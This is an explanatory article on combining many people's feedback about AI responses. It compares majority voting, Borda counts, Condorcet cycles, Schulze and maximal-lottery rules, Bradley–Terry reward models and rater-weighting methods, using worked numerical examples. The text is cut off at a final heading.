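# Combining many people's feedback on AI behaviour into one measure: optimised objectives compared with majority voting

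## What is being combined, and one example for comparing the methods

Aggregating human feedback means combining many people's judgments of an AI system's behaviour into one measure that the developer can act on. The judgments come from paid annotators, survey participants and ordinary users, who rate a chatbot's answers, compare them or comment on them. These people often disagree, so the developer needs a way to combine their judgments. One family of methods counts votes. The simplest is majority vote, which settles each question by choosing the answer more people gave and ignores how strongly they feel. The other family uses an objective function, a formula that scores each possible collective measure, and finds the one with the best score. A simple example is choosing the response with the highest average rating.

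Most of the vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, which grew out of eighteenth-century arguments about elections. A social choice rule is any procedure, such as majority vote, that turns individual rankings or votes into a collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, observed that little work had yet connected the theory with modern AI systems. They urged developers to use it when deciding whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the research that followed. They start from the premise that a developer who fits a single score to conflicting answers has already settled the conflict by some rule, even if nobody chose that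 rule or could name it.

### The forms feedback takes

The most common form of feedback is a pairwise choice, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most people find this easier than describing good behaviour in the abstract. Halpern and colleagues note that when annotators rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking into pairs. Some datasets also contain some information about how strongly annotators prefer a response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two of these in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, which holds about 10,000 pairs of responses, four annotators judge each pair and mark their favourite as significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, which holds about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators give each response its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the researchers infer a preference from the gap between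 two scores.

An approval requires less of people, who say only whether a response is acceptable. Users of Polis, an online platform for consulting the public, similarly agree with one another's statements, disagree or pass. Comments require more of people than any rating does, and they are the hardest to combine. Conitzer and colleagues proposed three tests for a form of feedback: people should find it natural to give, it should reveal something about their values, and developers should be able to align a system with it. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would pass the first and third tests but reveal nothing about their values. In 2024, they thought open comments passed the first two tests but failed the third, "at least, with current methods". Methods have since advanced, and in the study behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a language model read participants' written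 justifications and judged whether they supported a proposed change to the company's rules for its models.

Raters' answers can be arranged in a feedback matrix, a table with one row per rater and one column per item, where an item may be a response, a statement or a written criterion. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces the idea to semiometry, a technique of the late 1970s in which participants rated 200 to 300 words on a seven-point scale. A participant could fill a whole row, which nobody can do for a chatbot. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset for which about 1,000 participants saw up to 20 prompts each. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, so no participant covered more than about 2% of them.

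The developer can ignore the missing votes and use only the answers people gave, or predict the missing ones, in which case the headcount includes votes that nobody cast. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, fits a formula to the votes that users cast and uses it to estimate the rest. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, also fills in missing votes, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%, according to Revel and Pénigaud. Errors at that rate hardly matter for a statement that nearly everyone supports, but they matter a good deal for one that splits people six to four.

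### What developers do with the result

In training, the developer fits a reward model, which learns from human feedback to give any response a single score, and then adjusts the chatbot until it produces responses that score well. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference between the two scores. The reward model has to score responses that no annotator ever saw, so a list of winners would not be enough. Adjusting the chatbot can also magnify mistakes in the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that when a developer optimises hard against the scores, even a small gap between two responses' scores can shift a large share of the chatbot's output from one to the other.

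A less drastic use of the combined measure is to score a finished model. The *CoVal* participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and Hitzig and colleagues turned those ratings into a score for comparing one model's responses with another's. The score is diagnostic, and the developer may decide not to act on it.

Feedback can also change the rules that a company writes for its models. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of a series of prompts. It then had a language model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. This figure may slightly overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because the model that applied it had also been trained on human preference data. Where the rankings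 differed, staff drafted changes to the Model Spec. They adopted some, postponed others and set some aside because of principle or feasibility. Staff used the combined measure as advice in an internal review, a much weaker role than that of a reward model.

### Ten people and three responses

A small invented example is enough to show how the methods differ. Ten people each rate three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt on a scale from 0 to 10, and the matrix has no missing ratings.

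| Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people, each | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Four people, each | 0 | 8 | 6 |

In pairwise votes among the ten people, A beats B by six to four and C by six to four, and all ten prefer B to C. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who thought that such a candidate should win an election.

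Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda also wanted to count the size of each victory. Under his method with three responses, each rater gives two points to their favourite, one to the runner-up and none to the last. A gets 12 points from its six first places. B gets 14, with eight from the four people who rank it first and six from the six who rank it second. C gets 4. Dividing each total by the maximum of 20 gives what AI researchers call the Borda score, which is how often, on average, raters prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. The scores are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

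The remaining rows of the next table use the ratings themselves, first averaged and then converted to approvals, where a rating of 6 or more counts as "acceptable".

| Method | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majorities won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda points | 12 | 14 | 4 | B |
| Mean rating | 6.0 | 7.4 | 3.6 | B |
| Approval | 60% | 100% | 40% | B |

There is a decent case for either response. Six of the ten people want A, and they can fairly ask why their clear preference should lose to a smaller group's. But if B is chosen instead of A, each of the six loses three points and each of the other four gains eight, for a total of 18 lost and 32 gained. Comparing these totals is only valid if a point means the same to everybody.

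The conflict also arises without contrived numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with an example of 21 voters and four candidates in which three familiar rules produce three different winners. Plurality, which elects whoever has the most first places, elects a candidate whom 13 of the 21 voters rank last. Condorcet's criterion selects a second candidate, and Borda's count selects a third. The dispute over whether Condorcet's or Borda's approach is better is more than two centuries old, and philosophers and political scientists still take both sides. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, treats the choice of rule as itself a value judgment.

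### The ballot matters as well as the rule

Counting people's answers can favour either response, depending on the question. The table's approval row is a headcount too, and it favours B, so the table does not show a simple split between voting for A and optimisation for B. If a developer asks the ten people "is this response acceptable?" and counts the yeses, B wins unanimously. If the developer asks the same people, with the same opinions, "which of these two is better?", A wins. The result also depends on the bar for approval. If people approve only of responses they would rate 8 or more, A leads B by 60% to 40%.

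The list of responses on offer also matters. C is nobody's favourite, but removing it changes the Borda result, giving A six points and B four. The averages of A and B do not change.

Anyone who has the ratings can work out the rankings, the pairwise choices and, given a threshold, the approvals, but nobody can work out the ratings from these. Had the six people rated B at 0 instead of 7, their choices between A and B would be the same, but B's average would drop to 3.2 and A would win on the mean as well. An objective function that needs intensities therefore cannot recover them from simple choices, however many are collected.

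Many datasets collect only three to five judgments per pair, so the result also depends on who happens to be asked. If three of the ten people are picked at random to choose between A and B, a majority of the three will favour B one time in three. The "majority preference" in the training data is therefore an estimate of what the full group would have chosen, and a poor one on close questions.

### Voting rules that are also optimisation problems

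The two families overlap, because many voting rules amount to finding the smallest change to the ballots that would produce agreement and electing whoever would then win. Under plurality, for example, four people would have to change their ballots for everybody to put A first, compared with six for B and all ten for C, so A wins.

Borda's count also has this form, with a different unit of change. Let one swap mean exchanging two neighbours on one person's ranking. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules*, give the identity

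Borda points = n(m − 1) − K,

where n is the number of raters, m the number of responses, and K the number of swaps it takes to bring a response to the top of every ranking. With ten raters and three responses, n(m − 1) is 20. B needs one swap on each of six rankings, so K is 6 and B has 14 points. A needs two swaps on each of four rankings, which makes K equal to 8 and gives 12 points. Maximising Borda points and minimising swaps are the same calculation.

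The Kemeny rule also counts swaps, but it elects A. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes the rule as finding the complete ranking that is the fewest swaps away from everyone's ballots, then choosing the response at the top. Bringing all ten people to the order A, B, C takes eight swaps. Putting B on top everywhere takes only six, but the raters would still differ over whether A or C comes next, and settling that takes four more, for a total of ten. Both methods minimise swaps, but Borda's count requires agreement only on first place, while Kemeny's rule requires agreement on the whole order.

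Having such a form is not, by itself, much of a reason to favour a rule. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (2010) cites an earlier proof that every voting rule minimises some distance to some kind of consensus, if unnatural distances or unnatural kinds of consensus are allowed. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) similarly objects to a distance that compares election outcomes instead of ballots, because almost any rule would pass a test based on it.

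The useful contrast is between stating what one maximises and deciding each question by majority vote. A developer who says "we choose the highest mean rating" reveals the assumption that one person's 7 equals another's, which critics can then challenge. Other objectives carry other assumptions. A welfare function combines individual utilities, perhaps by their sum, minimum or product, and a bridging score is high only when people who usually disagree both approve of an item. Majority voting also has an objective, which is to overrule as few people as possible. If six people prefer A and four prefer B, it chooses A and counts the four objections equally, whether those people mildly dislike A or cannot stand it. A developer can use majority voting without having to state that assumption.

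### Error around a right answer, or different values

The right objective depends on why people disagree. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, distinguish two views of voting. In the first, preferences are personal, and people vote to find a compromise that serves the group's combined welfare. In the second, some options really are better than others, each ballot is a noisy estimate of which ones are better, and people vote to infer the truth.

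The second view shows what each rule assumes about raters' errors. Suppose that one of the three responses is truly best and that each rater judges independently. Conitzer and Sandholm show that Borda's count picks the response most likely to be best if raters place the best response first, second or last with chances in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Under that assumption, the ten rankings are four times as probable if B is best as they are if A is. The corresponding ratio for plurality is 2 : 1 : 1, and under it the same rankings are four times as probable if A is best as they are if B is. A's four last places are strong evidence against it under Borda's model, because a rater who doesn't put the best response first is twice as likely to put it second as last. Under plurality's model, second and last are equally likely, so a last place counts no more against A than a second place would. A developer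 could use prompts with known answers to test which model describes real annotators.

For prompts without known answers, the first view often fits better. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of responses where annotators disagreed about which was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They found such conflicts in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, then read samples by hand to classify the causes, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44% of conflicts respectively. Errors in the responses, which some annotators might miss or forgive, were a cause in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference and not from annotators' mistakes. They had to infer other people's motives, and when three of them checked the classification on fresh examples, they agreed only moderately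 (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, errors would have to be more than three times as common in MultiPref, and more than twice as common in HelpSteer2, to be involved in half of the conflicts.

Some of those conflicts fit neither view well. In one case, the chatbot had to pretend to be a database server. In one response it introduced itself as a server, and in the other it printed a command prompt and waited. Annotators who disagreed about which response was better may share all the relevant values but have understood the request differently. Such cases made up about a fifth of the conflicts, and clearer prompts would probably remove many of them.

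Much of the available data doesn't show how annotators' judgements were split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public preference datasets either use one annotator per example or reduce several annotators' labels to a single consensus label. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement.

One person's answer can also reflect both error and a difference of opinion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model in which each annotator has a personal view of the correct label and reports it with some error. A single rating per person cannot separate the two. Asking the same person again some weeks later can help, because a changed answer looks like error, while a consistent answer that differs from other people's looks like a difference of opinion.

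The ten raters gave response A six 10s and four 0s. Independent errors around one true value would scatter the ratings and almost never produce this split. Two tight clusters suggest that the raters used two standards or read the prompt in two ways, or that one whole group shares a misconception. If the prompt was a sum and A gives the right total, the four 0s are mistakes, and choosing B for its higher average means choosing a worse answer. If the prompt asked for a joke about a funeral, there are no mistakes for averaging to correct, and the developer who picks A or B is deciding which people will get a response they like less.

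## Counting votes: majority rule and other voting procedures

### The case for a majority vote

Among the ten raters, B had the higher mean because each of the four people who preferred it moved the average more than twice as much as each of the six who preferred A. Those four may have felt more strongly, or they may just tend to use the ends of a scale. One argument for majority voting is that it doesn't require us to find out which, because it counts each person's choice once. Anyone with the ballots can also recount them by hand, while nobody can check the inner workings of a reward model that way.

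Social choice theorists call this equal treatment anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies anonymity and two other conditions, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Neutrality means that the rule favours neither option, so if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too. Positive responsiveness means that if an option is tied or ahead and one person moves in its favour, it wins outright. Giving experts extra votes violates anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for change violates neutrality because it favours the status quo.

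May's theorem assumes ballots that record only which option a person prefers, if either, and not how strongly. It therefore gives a developer who has ratings no reason to discard them. The theorem also covers only two options, while a chatbot can answer a prompt in countless ways.

Another argument for voting applies when one answer is correct. In 1785 Condorcet showed that a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single rater, provided that the raters choose between two answers, judge independently and are each right with the same probability, above one half. If three raters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 raters the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time.

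This result, known as the jury theorem, depends heavily on its conditions. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the wrong answer is worded more confidently, the majority of 101 raters will be right about 2% of the time. If each rater is right 60% of the time but all 101 take their view from the same web page, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time.

The theorem's reasoning can even support giving votes unequal weight. When independent raters differ in accuracy, the most accurate rule multiplies each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the rater is right. One person who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five people who are each right 60% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues mention weighted majorities as an option for AI feedback, and leave open whether the democratic norms of elections should apply to it.

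### Majority labels in training

When several annotators have judged the same pair of responses, developers often take a majority vote and fit the reward model only to the winning answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this on purpose and treat disagreement among annotators as noise. In the ten-person example, the labels would be A over B, A over C and B over C. The first comes from a six-to-four split and the last from a unanimous vote, but the reward model is fitted to both in the same way.

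A reward model fitted to such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win. In an idealised case, with data on every pair and a separate score for each response, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. Majority labelling rounds the share of raters behind each preference to 0 or 1, so the Borda score becomes the fraction of majorities won. A wins two majorities, B one and C none, so A gets the top score. Without the rounding, B would come first, by 70% to 60%, so this apparently routine data cleaning changes which response the chatbot learns to prefer.

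Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that majority labelling gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a chatbot against a reward model, works well in practice even though in theory it violates several basic conditions for a voting rule. They argue that most comparisons have only one annotator, so the labels are already 0 or 1 and ordinary RLHF coincides with the majority-labelled (Copeland) version. They call this largely incidental, since it results from the cost of annotation, and suggest majority labelling for developers who collect several judgments per pair.

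Their guarantee concerns the Condorcet winner in the dataset, which may not be the Condorcet winner among the people. Suppose each pair in the example is labelled by one of the ten raters, chosen independently at random. A beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.6, and B always beats C. A then wins both its contests 36% of the time, B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and all three tie the other 24%. B is therefore slightly more likely than A to come first, even though six in ten people prefer A to either alternative. Labels from many similar prompts would reduce the effect of chance, but a reward model that averages them is again learning what share of raters prefers one response to another, which moves it back towards Borda's result.

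A developer can also keep the individual labels and change the loss, the penalty that the reward model is trained to minimise. Under the usual loss, a more lopsided vote produces a wider gap between two scores. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed a loss in which the benefit of widening a gap levels off, so that which response wins matters more than the margin. They prove that for any one pair, the response with majority support gets the higher score. With many responses, the method matches the Copeland rule less closely. Once the benefit has levelled off completely, the loss counts the individual judgments that a ranking contradicts, which is what the Kemeny rule minimises.

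Conitzer and colleagues prefer to make the voting rule explicit. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, the developer chooses and names a voting rule to combine the rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. Another proposal skips this training. When a user sends a prompt, the system generates many candidate responses, predicts how a representative set of people would rate each, and returns the winner of the simulated vote. Because nobody cast these votes, they cannot be recounted by hand.

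### When majorities contradict each other

Majority labels can be inconsistent with one another even when each person's ranking is consistent. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person ranks three responses X, Y, Z, another ranks them Z, X, Y, and a third ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is called a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule gives each response one win. Any set of scores must contradict at least one of the majorities, since X cannot score above Y, Y above Z and Z above X all at once.

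Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. With three responses and three raters who each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues also show that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, even when some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

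Those models probably overstate the problem. Real raters tend to agree that a correct answer beats gibberish, and when they do, popularity has no such limits. If people differ only along one scale, say from blunt to gentle, and like a response less the further it is from their ideal, an odd number of them can never produce a cycle, as the economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s. A cycle is also harmless when some other response beats everything in it, and Liu and colleagues give a four-response example of this. In their models, though, Condorcet winners become rare as well. With three raters, the chance that one exists is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses halve it. How often chatbot annotators produce cycles has to be measured, because it can't be derived from these theorems.

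Majorities can also clash across linked questions. Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot should give an output if, and only if, it is both safe and helpful. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators:

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluator 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority finds the output safe and helpful but votes against giving it. A developer who collects separate safety and helpfulness labels and combines them later would release the output, while one who asks only whether to give it would withhold it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority rule or otherwise, can always avoid such contradictions if it treats people equally and decides every question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question.

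One remedy that Conitzer and colleagues describe is to choose the consistent set of answers closest to what people reported. Here, three sets tie, each differing from the evaluators' reports in four places: "safe, helpful, give it", "safe, unhelpful, withhold it" and "unsafe, helpful, withhold it". Recounting the votes can't settle whether a wrongly released output is worse than a wrongly withheld one, so the developer still has to decide.

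### Rules that settle a cycle

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets every reasonable demand. Suppose a rule always produces a complete and consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options by looking only at how people rank those two. Then it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Conitzer and colleagues take the usual lesson, which is to relax the last demand and let other options affect the result. That leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree sharply. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters, here relabelled as raters of X, Y and Z:

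| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

In pairwise comparisons of three options, X beats Y by 12 votes to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. Borda's count elects Z, with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, drops Z and then elects X by 12 to 11. The Copeland rule gives a three-way tie because each option wins one comparison. As *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* points out, that rule ignores margins, so it treats X's one-vote win over Y the same as Z's seven-vote win over X.

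The Schulze rule does use the margins. It looks for chains of victories from one response to another, and each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. Y beats Z with 13 votes and Z beats X with 15, so Y has a chain of strength 13 to X. X's strongest chain to Y is its direct win with 12 votes, so Y ranks above X. Y also ranks above Z, by 13 to 12, and wins. For longer lists, *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* (2014) describes a method that starts with the table of pairwise counts and keeps replacing entries with the strengths of stronger chains until nothing changes. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups who disagree, uses the Schulze rule to choose among its drafts.

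Ranked pairs, a related rule, accepts the largest victories first and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts Z over X and Y over Z, skips X over Y, and so also elects Y. Both rules overrule the narrowest majority, here the 12 people who prefer X to Y against the 11 who prefer Y to X. This seems a sensible way to resolve a cycle, but it adds a principle to majority rule, which alone supports Y no more than X or Z.

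### Choosing by lottery

In the three-person cycle the margins are all equal, so the Schulze rule has no weakest majority to overrule. The three responses are in the same position, so picking one would be arbitrary. A maximal lottery instead assigns a probability to each response. This suits chatbots, which already vary their answers, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on controversial questions it may be fairer to vary the answer than to always give the same one.

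A maximal lottery is the solution to a game. Two players each name a response, and a player's payoff is the share of raters who prefer that player's response minus the share who prefer the opponent's. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. For the cycle, the payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
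| Y | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Z | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

A lottery is maximal if its average payoff is not negative against any response the opponent names. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of the three responses. The average payoff is (z − y)/3 against X, (x − z)/3 against Y and (y − x)/3 against Z. These add up to zero and none can be negative, so all three must be zero. The three probabilities are therefore equal, and each response gets a probability of one third.

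In the ten-person example, A beats both B and C by six to four, a margin of 0.2. If a lottery chooses B or C with total probability q, its average payoff against A is −0.2q. Only q = 0 avoids a loss, so the maximal lottery chooses A with certainty, as it would any Condorcet winner. For the 23 raters, the maximal lottery chooses Y with probability 7/11, X with probability 3/11 and Z with probability 1/11.

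*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for maximal lotteries with an example in which five people rank colours. Three rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. The Borda count elects red by seven points to six, although three of the five put blue first, and the paper calls this result counterintuitive. A maximal lottery chooses blue every time. Whether that is better depends on how much the two people who rank blue last dislike it, which the rankings don't show.

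Nobody can write out the game's table for every possible response to every prompt, so Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, approximates the solution by training. Developers first fit a preference model, which takes a prompt with two responses and predicts the chance that a person would prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't score each response separately, so it can represent a cycle. The chatbot then plays against versions of itself. Each side produces a response, the preference model estimates which one people would prefer, and training makes winning responses more likely. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Halpern and colleagues note that for one prompt with a fixed list of responses, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers add a penalty for straying from the original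 chatbot, which shifts the result towards what that chatbot already tended to produce. Halpern and colleagues also report that, in theory, no method working from such comparisons has a substantially better worst-case guarantee for total welfare.

Liu and colleagues present the method as a way to preserve minority preferences, because the chatbot varies its responses when there is no Condorcet winner. When there is one, the chatbot always gives that response, so in the ten-person example the four people who rate A at 0 would get A every time. Xiao and colleagues propose instead that when people split three to two between two responses, the chatbot should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. For longer lists, they suggest approximating each response's probability by the share of people who rank it first. In the ten-person example, the chatbot would then give A 60% of the time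 and B 40%, the same odds as picking one rater at random and giving that person's favourite response. The minority would sometimes get its favourite, but none of the ten people would get theirs every time.

### What to settle before the vote

A developer who has chosen a voting rule still has to design the ballot. The safety example shows that asking people about the parts of a question can produce the opposite answer to asking about the whole. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose how to respond, with rankings, rough ratings or free text that a language model converts into a partial ranking. This would make it easier to take part, but anyone who wants to recount the votes would have to trust the model's conversion.

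The result also depends on the threshold. If the developer requires more than two thirds instead of a simple majority, A no longer beats B or C in the ten-person example, and only the unanimous preference for B over C stands. The developer then needs a default to decide between A and B. However, the higher threshold prevents cycles among three responses. Each rater can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so average support for the three cannot exceed two thirds. With k responses, the threshold that rules out every cycle is (k − 1)/k, which is close to unanimity for a long list.

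Ties are common in small panels. If four of the ten raters compare A with B, they split two to two in 43% of the possible panels. An odd number of raters prevents ties when everyone must choose, but some datasets, including MultiPref, use four. *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016) describes a version of the Copeland rule in which each tie earns α points, with α set by the organiser between 0 and 1. The value of α can decide the winner. Among five responses, one with two wins and two losses gets 2 points, while one with a win, a loss and two ties gets 1 + 2α. The second response scores higher if α is more than one half.

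The agenda, meaning the list of options and the order in which people vote on them, can matter even more. In the three-person cycle, if the developer compares two responses and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the result.

Near-duplicates on the list cause trouble too. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, the 52% split evenly between them, and the option with the most first places wins, the group goes to the Indian restaurant. Duplicates can also change the result under Copeland's rule. If the developer adds a paraphrase of X to the cycle, and people slightly prefer the original, then Z gains a second win, Y gains a second loss, and Y drops out of the tie. Under the Schulze rule, adding an exact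 copy cannot change which of the other responses wins. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries either, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however close the resemblance. Chatbots produce paraphrases all the time, so a developer who counts votes should group similar responses first.

The list may also leave out the option people most want. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the first collective decision should be whether to build an AI system for a given use. Raters who can only choose between two responses cannot reject both.

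Finally, a quorum sets how many votes a comparison needs before it counts. In a mostly empty feedback matrix, some pairs may have dozens of votes and others only one. If a large population is split 60 to 40, the majority of three randomly sampled people will disagree with the population's majority 35% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2%, by the same arithmetic as the jury theorem. A high quorum requires collecting more votes and leaves some responses with fewer valid contests than others, so the developer should compare the share of contests won instead of the number. People from a single country could meet a quorum based on total votes, so a developer who wants several groups to be heard needs a minimum for each. If the groups differ in size, the developer must also decide whether to count people or groups.

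## Fitting one shared score to everyone's answers

A vote ranks only the responses that people voted on. Developers also need scores for responses that nobody has rated, so many of them fit the score that best predicts the pooled answers. The usual method is to estimate how reliable each rater is when questions have a right answer, and to use the Bradley–Terry model for preferences. In either case, the developer minimises a prediction error without explicitly choosing a voting rule. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the formula for the error still acts as a voting rule, even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

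### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

When raters are independent and the question is yes-or-no, the best weight for each rater is ln(p/(1 − p)), as described earlier, where p is the rater's accuracy. A rater with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and five raters with p = 0.6 have a combined weight of 2.03. If the first rater says yes and the other five say no, the weighted answer is yes, but the probability that it is correct is only about 54%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) notes that when all raters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule reduces to a majority vote.

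The formula requires each rater's accuracy, which developers rarely know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to estimate it without an answer key. Their problem was patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true value may be unavailable. The method starts from a guess at each answer, often the majority vote. It then repeats two steps:

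1. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing that rater's answers with the current guesses.
2. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.

The process stops when the estimates settle. In the full model, each rater has a separate error rate for each true answer. One rater may catch nearly every harmful response but also flag many harmless ones, while another may rarely flag harmless responses but miss many harmful ones. Developers can anchor the estimates with some items whose true answers are known. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled items in this way before combining the labels of two AI classifiers.

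On factual tasks, the extra work can improve accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. Majority voting recovered the right label for 85.4% of items and Dawid–Skene for 88.7%. In a separate simulation, two of the twelve annotators were adversarial, meaning they were wrong more often than right, and errors depended on the true category. Dawid–Skene then led by 8.7 to 10.8 points, partly because counting votes cannot correct for a rater who errs mostly in one direction.

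The weights are only as good as the accuracy estimates, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the classic proof of the formula doesn't cover estimated accuracies. The estimates are least reliable for people who have rated few items. Someone who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting at least nine out of ten items right, so about five in a hundred such raters would look like experts.

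*Towards Group Learning* (2022) states a more basic condition, that the question has only one right answer. Suppose the ten raters from the earlier example judge many responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and the six and the four apply different standards. If the method estimates accuracy at 95% for each of the six and 70% for each of the four, their weights are 2.94 and 0.85, so one of the six outweighs three of the four. The four may have made no mistakes, but the method can only treat their disagreement with the larger group as error.

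This happens with real annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites a finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically differ from crowd workers over what counts as hate speech. Whichever group is outnumbered in the pool will look inaccurate. The paper adds that annotators' decisions are often correlated. Dawid–Skene assumes that raters err independently, so it treats ten people who share a bias as ten separate confirmations. More ratings would not necessarily help. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes evidence from a language task that disagreement persists as ratings accumulate. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) concludes that treating disagreement as noise silences minority views, particularly on toxicity and safety. That seems right for questions of offence or taste, but when the question is whether a drug dose is correct, giving everyone equal weight would discard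 useful information about who knows the answer.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model needs no right answer. It gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that people prefer y to z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 means 73%. To fit the scores, the developer adds up a penalty for every comparison in the data,

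ln(1 + e^(−(score of the preferred response − score of the other))),

and finds the scores that make the total, called the loss, as small as possible. These are also the scores under which the observed answers are most probable. Only differences between scores matter, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the developer can fix one of them at any value.

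In the ten-person example, six people rank the responses A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. With C fixed at 0, the best fit gives A a score of about 1.24 and B about 1.55. B comes first, although six of the ten prefer A to B.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit ranks A and B in the wrong order because the same two scores must also account for the comparisons with C. Swapping the scores of A and B would reduce the loss on the A–B comparisons by about 0.62, but it would add about 0.62 each on the A–C and B–C comparisons, raising the total loss from 16.8 to 17.4.

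### Why the fit follows Borda's ranking

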